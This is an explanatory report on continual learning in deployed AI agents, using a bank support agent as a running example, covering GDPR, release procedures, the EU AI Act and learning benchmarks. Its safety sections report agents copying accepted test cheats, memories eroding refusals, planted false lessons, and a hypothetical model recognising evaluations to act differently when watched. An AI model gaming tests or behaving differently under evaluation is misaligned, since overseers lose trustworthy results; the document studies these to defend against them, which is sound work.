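Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. In a second essay that December, Patel (2025) wrote that if models were about to learn this way, AI companies would have little reason to train them in advance on skills such as using Excel. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that the lack of this ability is a major obstacle, according to Transformer.

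The experiments on compaction showed that summaries do lose important details, as Patel argued. But Patel's claim that users are "stuck with the abilities you get out of the box" is too strong. The model in the Apple study improved from 28.8% to 49.4% with no change to its weights. It could read whole past attempts, which is more like watching the previous student play than reading notes about the performance. A program also graded those attempts, whereas no program can reliably judge whether an edit suits Patel's audience.

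Patel also considered having a model turn general feedback into practice problems and train on them, but thought this sounded very hard. Tan and colleagues' practice method is a simple version of this idea, and it modestly improved a small model with only one piece of feedback per task.

In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that such training could resemble human learning. Greenblatt thinks current models mainly need to get better at judging their own work and learning from fewer examples. Kongsilp's experiments with polite shoppers support the point about judgement.

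In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect human-written data to run short as a source of progress, and they want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience. They argue that rewards should come from real consequences, because an expert who judges an action in advance may not recognise a better one. At the bank, that means rewarding the agent when the replacement card arrives instead of asking someone to rate its plan.

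A footnote in the essay allows adaptation "by any means", including in context, though people sometimes read the essay's argument as a case for constantly changing weights. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. The bank can make some of those updates by editing its notes. Learning from experience is also risky when mistakes affect customers. An agent could find the card rule by trial and error, but a colleague who already knows it can explain it in one sentence.

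In Patel's 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said that combining two existing methods, broad training and learning in context, "may just be enough" for AI systems that work like a country of geniuses. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and he described lengthening contexts as an engineering problem. He also said that Anthropic was working on models that learn on the job and had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

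Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code is a written memory the model can read and most jobs have nothing like it. Patel also said that context lengths had grown little since 2023 and that people found models less reliable with very long contexts.

The capacity figures suggest that long context alone won't be enough for a busy support agent. At the rate in Mirtaheri and colleagues' coding tests, a million-token context would hold attempts at about 85 tasks. Written lessons take much less space, but a person or a system has to write them, and a longer context can't supply a rule that nobody has recorded. The skipped checks also show that more experience in the context can make an agent careless.

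Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Published methods haven't reached that point, since they still cause forgetting, need many graded attempts, or depend on what fits in the context. But the bank can teach its agent the card rule without waiting for a solution. The dispute matters more for skills that people learn through months of practice and can't easily explain. Training seems worth trying for those skills, although its gains over using context well have so far been small.

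### Personal data

Customers' conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes details of illness or debt. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, for example when the company no longer needs it. The company normally has a month to respond. There are exceptions. For example, a bank must keep some transaction records by law, but that duty is unlikely to justify keeping a customer's story in an agent's memory.

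If the story is in a note, staff can find and delete it. They also have to delete it from backups, the search index and any lesson a model produced by merging it with other stories. This takes some care, but they can check the result by searching again.

If the bank has trained a model on the conversation, there is no entry to delete. Further training can make the model less likely to repeat an address, but it may still do so when someone words the question differently. The dependable remedy is to go back to a version of the model from before the bank used the conversation and train again without that conversation. This takes less computation with an adapter, because the bank has to retrain only the adapter, provided it has kept a list of the conversations it used.

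The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a company can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Regulators should decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, whether by deliberate extraction or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can go as far as ordering the company to delete it.

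The bank also needs to know whether its suppliers train on its data. Under their 2025 terms, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trained on business customers' data by default. Both could train on consumers' chats, depending on each user's settings. If a user allowed training, Anthropic kept their chats for up to five years. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a personal account may therefore expose it to training that the bank's contract rules out. The support agent's vendor may have different terms from the model's supplier. Intercom, for example, trains its own models on support conversations. Because terms change, the bank should check its current contracts.

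The card rule contains no personal data, although the case that revealed it does. The bank can store the rule with a case number instead of the customer's details, so staff can erase the case and keep the rule. If the bank later wants training examples, it can write conversations with invented customers.

### Where to put the card rule

The bank can decide where a lesson belongs by asking these questions in order.

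1. Does the lesson concern only one customer? If so, it belongs in that customer's record, where the agent can look it up. The card rule applies to every damaged card.
2. Can the bank make the lesson unnecessary? Repairing the card system would be best, but the agent needs the rule until that happens.
3. Can someone write it down? The card rule takes one sentence, so the bank should add it to the manual and the external memory. The entry should cover only damaged cards and tell the agent to check the card's number and status first.
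4. Would it be dangerous for the search to miss it? Without the card rule, an order fails and a colleague has to fix it, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. The rule can stay out of the standing instructions. A ban on closing a card without the customer's consent should go in them.
5. Does the agent still fail after the rule is in place? The bank should test it on new requests about damaged and mislaid cards. If the search misses the rule, the bank should improve the search. If the agent retrieves the rule but ignores it, a stronger model may help.
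6. Would training help with what remains? It might, if the bank has many examples, a reliable measure of success and permission to use the data. It should train the agent to apply whatever rules it retrieves and to check each case, because that skill will still be useful after the card rule has gone.

Once the bank repairs its card system, staff only have to delete the entry and take the extra sentence out of the manual.

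## Keeping a changing system safe

A safety test applies to the version of a system that the testers examined. When the bank retrains its support agent or adds lessons to the agent's memory, customers get a version that nobody has tested. The old results may still hold, but the bank needs a reason to think so.

### How test results go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three ways that test results could become outdated if CodeBot, its hypothetical coding assistant, updated its weights during ordinary conversations.

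CodeBot might gain an ability it lacked when evaluators examined it. For example, security researchers have legitimate reasons to discuss software vulnerabilities with CodeBot, and after six months of these conversations it could know far more about how to exploit such vulnerabilities. The evaluators' report that CodeBot had limited ability would then be out of date, even though nobody meant to teach it anything dangerous.

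CodeBot might also become less willing to refuse requests. Users sometimes object when it refuses, and many of them have a good reason, such as testing their own company's security. If training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it learns to give in when someone objects. The bank's agent could change in the same way. Most customers who complain about an identity check are who they say they are, so an agent trained to satisfy them would gradually check less often.

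Finally, CodeBot might learn to recognise tests. Evaluators tend to ask formal, systematic questions. If CodeBot became more cautious whenever it saw such questions, the tests would no longer show how it treats ordinary users. More frequent testing could make this worse, because CodeBot might learn from the test conversations.

These scenarios are thought experiments without measurements. They also apply best to a model that changes continuously, whereas Intercom and Cursor release fixed versions. The Initiative accepts that a test of a fixed version stays valid until the next update, when developers can test again. Periodic releases therefore deal with most of the problem of growing abilities and weakening refusals, as long as developers repeat safety tests as well as skill tests. Periodic releases don't prevent a model from recognising when it is being tested, because a fixed model can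 do that too.

Outside evaluators also can't keep up with fast release cycles. With a release every five hours, an evaluation that takes three weeks is about 100 releases out of date when it ends.

Experiments show that an agent's memory can make it less safe even when its weights stay the same. The Initiative leaves stored memories out of its argument because an operator can delete a harmful document, but someone has to notice the harm first.

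### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, but a model can forget this training like any other.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data has no harmful purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 gave 31.8% of the responses the worst of five ratings. Some categories, including fraud and malware, were consistently more vulnerable than others.

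Mixing in examples of refusals reduced the share of worst-rated responses to 21.8% with 250 examples and 19.7% with 500. With 1,000, the share was 22.1%, and the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning. Large learning rates and small batches tended to do more damage, which is another reason for the bank to try a low learning rate first.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but later research found a similar decline. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested models that had improved by training on problems they set themselves. Every model became less safe, even when its training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps of training, with measurements every 10 steps. A short round of extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still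 below its level before the self-training.

### Memory and tools can weaken them too

Shao and colleagues also had a coding agent work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With the strategies in its context and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and it produced working malicious code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

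The researchers suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. When they told the agent to treat its memories only as references and make its own decision, it refused 66.9% of the requests, which recovered less than a third of the loss.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent received ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which led it to associate refunds with good ratings. Each test had only ten requests, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. Still, the logs suggest that one bad lesson can be enough to cause it. At the bank, the agent could learn such a lesson by skipping an identity check for a customer who is then grateful.

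In a larger test, seven models received invented records in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. They made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with 0% without the records. The researchers designed the records to elicit unsafe choices, so the result shows that memory can lead a capable model to make them, but not how often this happens in practice.

Some agents also write small programs and save them as tools. In one example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could identify patients. Eight models were tested on 25 pairs of tasks in which the second task had a possible security risk. On average, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time.

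Even a change in workflow can make a system less safe. When an automatic optimiser had a coding agent write three answers and choose the best, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to favour detailed answers, including harmful ones. A bank therefore has to test the model together with its memory, tools and instructions.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

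Agents that share records can also learn bad habits from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to satisfy a test. The study's main model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

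Agents with fixed weights worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier work. The file marked code as accepted if it passed the tests, one of which was faulty. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats gave only limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Adding a note to the file that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests two explanations, which may both be right. Acceptance may signal that cheating is allowed, and rejection removes that signal. The file also shows the agent a method that works when every honest attempt fails, and the agent can still see that method after a rejection.

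Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent warned its teammates about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of them cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had access to an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

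Agents at a bank may cheat less than those in Vaid's experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no honest solution could pass the tests, whereas a bank's agent can usually complete a request honestly. Cheating also spread less through written notes than within a conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty file. Fresh agents that received only notes from an agent exposed to the cheat cheated 39% of the time.

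But suppose the bank counts a card request as resolved when an agent closes the ticket. If an agent closes a ticket after a failed order, the system saves the conversation as a success for other agents to read. The bank should instead wait for evidence that the agent can't produce by itself, such as the customer activating the new card. Vaid similarly recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Removing a bad example from the shared memory is probably also safer than labeling it as rejected, although Vaid did not test this.

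### False feedback and planted memories

Some people may try to mislead a learning system. False ratings can distort training. If an agent saves a false statement as a lesson, that can change what it tells later customers, which tools it uses or what information it reveals. The refund case suggests that very little misleading feedback may be enough to change an agent with a memory.

The number of people a false note can affect depends on who shares the memory. A false note in one customer's record mainly affects that customer. In a memory shared across the bank, it can affect anyone whose request retrieves it. If a vendor trains a shared model on the bank's conversations, the note could also affect customers of other companies. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of only six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with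 2% of the others.

The main safeguard is to control what can become a shared lesson. A customer's message can be evidence about that customer's case, but it shouldn't create a rule for the whole bank. Before saving a rule, the system should check it against the bank's own records, and a person should approve any rule that affects money, identity checks or account access. The bank can also limit how much one account's feedback counts in training, and record the source of each lesson so staff can find and remove all those from a suspicious account.

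These checks will miss some attacks. When Shao and colleagues asked agents to turn outside software with hidden malicious code into tools, the model that refused most often did so only 7% of the time. When it was told to check for safety first, it refused 69% of the time. The bank therefore needs limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement. For example, the card system can keep a card open until the customer has passed an identity check and agreed to close it.

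### A release procedure

Shao and colleagues provide a checklist for agents that change themselves, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting a system's changes and logging what it has learned. The bank could turn these ideas into a six-step release procedure.

1. **Save a complete version.** Record the weights, instructions, memory and tools together, because a change to any of them can affect safety.
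2. **Run a fixed set of regression tests, as Cursor does.** Block the release if the agent carries out a request that it must refuse, such as closing someone else's card.
3. **Limit the change.** Give the old and new versions the same 1,000 requests and compare their actions. If more than, say, 2% differ, staff should review the differences before release. Compare the new version with the original one too.
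4. **Release to a few customers first.** Send the new version 1% of conversations, and have staff approve serious steps such as closing a card.
5. **Log what the system learned.** Record which lessons and conversations went into the update and who approved it. Neither the agent nor its operators should be able to alter this log.
6. **Prepare a rollback.** Keep the last good version ready and practise switching back to it. The rollback has to restore the memory as well, or the old model may retrieve the same bad lesson.

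A rollback doesn't reopen closed cards, so the bank also needs a list of the customers the faulty version served. Any later version trained from the faulty one may have inherited the problem.

The procedure is too slow to run for every new note in the memory. The bank could collect routine notes and release them once a day. If a fault needs an urgent workaround, staff could approve its note separately and run only the tests for related requests and refusals.

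Tests of behaviour cover only a small sample of what customers might ask. The Initiative suggests also checking whether the model's internal mechanisms for refusing requests survive each update, but acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

Vaid's study gives an early example of reading a model's internal activity. It scored a small model's activity on a scale where 0 matches working alone and 1 matches being told that cheating was allowed. The score was 0.49 after the model saw a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without a label. The two 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the score is far from a reliable warning sign.

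### How much testing is enough

Suppose each update has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss. With one update every five hours, the bank makes 144 updates in a 30-day month. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one such fault reaches customers is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.51,

or about 51%. A bank that released one update a month with the same chance of a missed fault would have a monthly risk of only 0.5%.

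That comparison favours the slower bank too much. A monthly update contains more changes, so it is probably more likely to contain a fault, and the fault could stay in use for a month instead of five hours. Even so, to keep the risk of missing a serious fault in a month below 5%, the faster bank would have to miss one in fewer than about 0.036% of its updates.

A perfect test score also leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the agent passes 300 randomly chosen tests. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.01, so the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 conversations a day, a 1% rate would still mean 100 failures. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the agent would have to pass about 3,000 tests in a row.

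This calculation works only if the tests resemble real requests and the developers haven't adjusted the agent to pass them. If the bank reuses the 300 tests for every update and keeps revising the agent until it passes, the 1% limit no longer applies. The bank needs a fixed set of tests to compare versions and new ones to estimate the failure rate.

A small first release has the same limitation. If the new version handles 1% of 10,000 daily conversations, it takes three days to handle 300. In five hours it handles about 21, and there is about an 81% chance that a fault affecting 1% of conversations would appear in none of them. The bank would have to start with a larger share of customers or update less often. Even then, it could miss faults that take longer to show, such as a card sent to the wrong address.

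### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these include systems used in employment, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. An agent that assesses whether customers can repay a loan would probably be covered, but one that only replaces bank cards probably would not.

A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must be assessed again after a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains how this applies to systems that keep learning. Under Article 43(4), a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it before the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Learning that goes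 beyond the planned limits may require a new assessment.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. According to the text on the AI Act Explorer website, providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. For example, a loan system might wrongly reject applicants from one district. The bank would have no record of those applicants repaying loans, so training on its records could not correct the mistake.

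CERRE identifies several unclear cases. Retraining a hiring system on the latest year's applications may change how accurately it assesses different groups, even though the retraining looks routine. Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one may be a substantial change unless the first assessment anticipated it. When CERRE published its analysis in June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on these questions.

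An acceptable update to one system can also cause trouble in another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. An update that makes the risk estimates more accurate could make the alarms less reliable, because the second system was tuned to the old estimates.

A small first release may still fall under the Act, which exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A bank therefore can't assume that a trial with 1% of customers is exempt just because it's small. High-risk systems have a separate, regulated route for real-world tests.

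These requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for systems in the areas that Arthur Cox lists. For AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers postponed the requirements partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Many other parts of the Act already apply.

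### Change plans for medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI include a plan for future changes in a device's original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explained when the first final version of the guidance appeared. The current final version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

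According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. For example, a plan for an image-reading system might cover retraining on images from a new type of scanner and set a minimum accuracy that the retrained system must reach before release.

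Generative AI is harder to fit into such a plan because one model can do many things. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to seek views on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI and monitor them after release. The paper sets no new rules. Taylor (2026) reported in October that AI was among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 financial year.

The bank could write a similar plan for its support agent, even though the agent isn't a medical device. It couldn't have listed the card rule in advance, because nobody had written the rule down, but it could allow the agent to learn new steps in existing procedures if each one passes the tests. Because the card step closes a customer's card, the plan should also require someone in the card department to approve it.

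## Testing whether a deployed system has learned

Suppose the bank's support agent resolved 60% of requests without human help in January and 68% in June, and the bank gave the agent a memory in between. The memory might explain the increase, but at least four other changes could also have produced it.

### Why a rising resolution rate proves little

The requests may have become easier. Suppose the agent resolved 90% of simple requests and 40% of hard ones in both months. If simple requests made up 40% of all requests in January, the overall rate was 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. If their share rose to 56% by June, perhaps because a new app prompted many password questions, the overall rate rose to 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.68, even though the agent was no better at either kind of request.

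The bank's supplier may also have switched to a stronger model, or staff may have rewritten the manual. Or more customers may have given up, which raises the rate if the bank counts every conversation that ends without a handover as resolved.

The bank can separate learning from most of these explanations with a matched stateless run. It runs the same agent on the same requests, with the same model, documents and tools, but starts every conversation with an empty memory. Easier requests, a stronger model and a better manual raise the scores of both runs, so subtracting the stateless score from the original score largely cancels their effects and leaves the effect of the memory.

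Customers who give up will bias the comparison between the two runs unless they are equally common in both, and an agent might learn to discourage people from asking. The bank should therefore score the agent from its own records, for example by checking whether the customer activated the new card.

The subtraction can also remove gains that came from use. If the manual improved because a system like Amazon's found gaps in it, the improvement raises both scores and cancels out. To count it, the bank needs another run with January's manual. Similarly, a model that the bank has trained on live conversations keeps what it learned even when its memory is empty, so the comparison run needs the original weights.

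### Gain and normalised gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, turn this comparison into a measure. They call the score on a problem its reward, and define the gain on problem t as

gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(stateless).

A hard problem lowers both terms, so a system doesn't lose gain just because it met difficult problems. To combine scores from different kinds of work, they divide the average gain by the headroom, which is the most the system could have gained:

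normalised gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average reward with experience, r₀ is the average stateless reward and r_max is the highest average reward possible. If an agent scores 0.6 with experience and 0.4 without, its gain is 0.2. If the maximum is 1.0, the largest possible gain is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the normalised gain is 0.2/0.6, or one third.

An agent that improves from 0.1 to 0.4 also has a normalised gain of one third, but customers would much prefer the one that scores 0.6. The bank needs to look at both the gain and the reward. The ratio also becomes unstable when headroom is small. If an agent already scores 0.95 without memory, a rise to 0.97 counts as 40% of the headroom, even though two lucky results in a hundred tests would produce it.

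### Scoring each task before learning from it

In score-then-update testing, the tester records the agent's score on each task before feedback from that task reaches the agent's memory. The agent then moves on to the next task. The feedback therefore can't raise the score on the task it came from, and the tester doesn't have to set aside separate tasks for testing.

Suppose ten customers report damaged cards. The agent fails the first, receives the correction and succeeds with the other nine, so its average score is 0.9. The stateless agent fails all ten, so the gain is 0.9. If the bank had supplied the correction before scoring all ten requests, it would have reported 1.0 and hidden the first customer's failed order. The timing of the feedback should also be realistic. If the bank normally learns of a misdirected card after two weeks, the test should withhold that information for two weeks.

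*MetaClaw* (2026) contains a test close to this design, with 346 questions spread over 30 simulated workdays. Each question comes with the outcome of the previous one. *SCLATE* (2026) used a 346-round version of this test to compare ten combinations of harness and memory with ten models. Every combination that included a memory beat the same harness without one. But adding a separate memory system to a harness that already had its own lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

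The order of the tasks also matters, because a lesson from the third task can't help with the second. Cheng and colleagues, who filed lessons by type of fault, shuffled their tasks into 27 random orders and ran each order both with their memory system and with an agent that never updated its memory. The average difference was 0.055, and using many orders makes it less likely that one lucky order caused it.

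### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues released their benchmark in June 2026. It has six sequences with 301 problems in all. The agent fixes bugs in two Python projects, maps the radio channels in use across a band, estimates survival rates for a fictional disease, answers questions about an unfamiliar database, plays poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecasts furniture sales.

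A sequence of problems had to meet three criteria. It needed headroom, meaning that systems start well below the maximum score because they lack knowledge that general training doesn't supply. Its problems had to share a hidden structure, such as the conventions of one database. And the early problems had to produce feedback that helps with later ones. The card rule would qualify, since no model could know it in advance, every damaged card involves it, and each failed order provides a clue. A series of problems from an ordinary benchmark would fail, because benchmark makers choose problems that are varied and independent. Two or three experts in each field then checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

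The database sequence has 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The column names are abbreviations, and electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers where the electronics reviews are can count the verified purchases with one query and score about 0.93. If it has to find the reviews again and uses three queries in total, it scores 0.80.

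After question 20, the database changes without notice. A second column holds the current electronics prices, but the old column remains. One table gets a new name and loses some rows, and a replacement appears beside it. Some review dates disappear from their original column. An agent that trusts its earlier notes can therefore run a query that raises no error but returns the wrong answer.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best on this sequence. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, it scored 22.05 out of 40 with experience and 8.20 without. Its normalised gain was 13.85/31.80, or 43.6%.

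The next table gives averages over all six sequences for eight of the twelve systems, using results from the first version of the paper. Full context keeps the whole history in the model's context. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. With the notepad, the model writes its own notes. ACE is the playbook method introduced by Zhang and colleagues. Normalised reward compares every system with the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without experience.

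| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 8.0% | $7.6 |
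| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.3 |

Full context with Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on both measures, while ACE cost the most and gained little. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did beat ACE and the notepad, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as full context. Keeping the whole history was practical because each sequence had only 12 to 120 problems, but it wouldn't be at a busy bank.

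Notes can make a model perform much worse. In the poker sequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the game's unit of betting) over 120 hands with a notepad, compared with 317 without its notes.

The true margins of error are wider than the published ones, because the researchers ran each stateless baseline only once and calculated the margins as if that score were exact. They ran each system with experience five times, except for one that they ran once. On the software sequence, five systems built on GPT-5.4 had stateless scores between 8.1 and 10.0 out of 19. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between the systems, but chance probably contributed. Mem0 had a lower baseline than ACE there, so its gain was nearly twice as large even though ACE finished with the higher score.

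### Early beliefs that don't change

Asawa and colleagues found that systems often form a wrong belief early and keep it, even after feedback that their answers are wrong. The database change suggests how this could happen. An agent notes at question 5 which column holds the electronics prices. After question 20 it reads the same column, gets a plausible number and receives a score of 0. The agent can't tell from the score which step was wrong, so it may rewrite the rest of its query and keep using the old column. A note that was wrong from the first few questions can persist in the same way, because later work builds on it.

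Agents can also react too strongly to the latest result. In the sales sequence, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. A round later it decided it had underestimated demand, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over four years. The only grade it received was a combined score for 75 forecasts, and the change in that score, from 0.945 to 0.936, was very little evidence for either decision.

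Other agents had the right information and didn't use it. In the fifteenth disease study, one agent gave the same survival figures for 28 of the 36 patient groups. It reasoned that the variables defining those groups belonged to some other study, although it had seen those variables in earlier studies.

The bank could make wrong beliefs easier to correct by storing the date and evidence for each lesson, and by telling the agent to suspect the lesson first when a familiar procedure starts to fail. The bank would still have to test whether the agent follows that instruction.

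### Newer models and the Claude Fable results

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard covers the same six sequences under the name Task Suite 1.0. In late November 2026, its totals differed slightly from those in the June paper. Full context and Claude Code, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied for the highest gain at 24.1%, and ACE had 7.7%. The results for the radio sequence are identical in both, so the difference probably comes from how the scores are combined.

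The leaderboard lists the same twelve systems as the paper. None of them uses a Claude Fable model, so there is no Fable score to compare with the 24.1%. According to Snorkel AI, Anthropic used the benchmark when it released Fable and showed Fable ahead of systems built on Opus or Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Fable to distil general rules and manage its own memory.

Fable does appear in a similar test, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which a model plays an obscure board game ten times and takes notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games. To measure learning, Epoch subtracts the score from a separate run of only two games, which works much like a stateless baseline because it leaves little time to practise. In July 2026, the differences were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five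 objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The June results for older models therefore probably understate what current ones can learn.

Epoch AI also had to separate learning from other causes of a high score. GPT-6 Astra's results jumped partly because it exploited a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy, so Epoch banned the card. Making models condense their context at 250,000 tokens instead of near their limit also changed scores, lowering Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 percentage points and raising GPT-5.5's by 13.3. An outside audit found that agents left contradictions in their notes, which is consistent with the stubborn beliefs that Asawa and colleagues found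 in their tests.

### Extra attempts and related tasks

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, controls how many attempts and how much feedback an agent gets. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and the agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, the agent first lists which bug fixes affect a company's chip, then uses the list to explain why a counter on the chip is wrong. The agent's weights stay fixed, but it can carry notes and skills from task to task.

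The researchers ran 17 combinations of harness and model through the whole exam twice, first with a single attempt at each level, then with feedback and a second attempt after a failure. The feedback and second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, passing 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. In the second run, it passed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks.

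An agent could pass a level because it remembered something from earlier or because it already knew how to do the work. These percentages don't separate the two because they aren't compared with a stateless baseline. The paper acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would take a matched run that resets the agent before each task.

An agent that fails a level never attempts the later ones, and the exam counts those as failures, so a drop in passes from level to level doesn't necessarily mean that the agent does worse at the later levels. In the second run, Claude Opus 5 passed the first level in 103 tasks and the fifth in 28. Of the tasks in which it passed the first level, it also passed the second in 66%. The equivalent rates for the third, fourth and fifth levels were 69%, 85% and 70%. These rates show no steady decline, although the tasks that remain at the later levels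 may be the easier ones.

*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses streams of tasks and controls how the tasks in each stream relate to each other. In some streams, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In others, there is no guarantee that anything carries over. The tasks include coding, research and reasoning about text.

The streams with reusable parts showed much more clearly which memory designs learned than the unplanned streams, which revealed little difference between designs. On unplanned streams and separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent perform worse. A bank that tests its agent's memory on a random mix of requests could therefore conclude that the memory is useless, when the requests just had little in common.

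The studies disagree about how much a memory system adds. Asawa and colleagues found that the simplest approach was hard to beat, even though their sequences share structure, so a good memory should help. The harness made a large difference in the *Continual Learning Exam*, where the same six models, allowed a second attempt, passed an average of 28.2% of levels with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. But the two harnesses differ in more than their memories, so this doesn't contradict Asawa and colleagues. The clearest conflict with their finding comes from *SCLATE*, where every memory system helped. One possible reason is that *SCLATE*'s simulated office has consistent rules and gives feedback on each question, while in Asawa and colleagues' poker task a good decision can lose and a bad one can win.

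### A test plan for a live support agent

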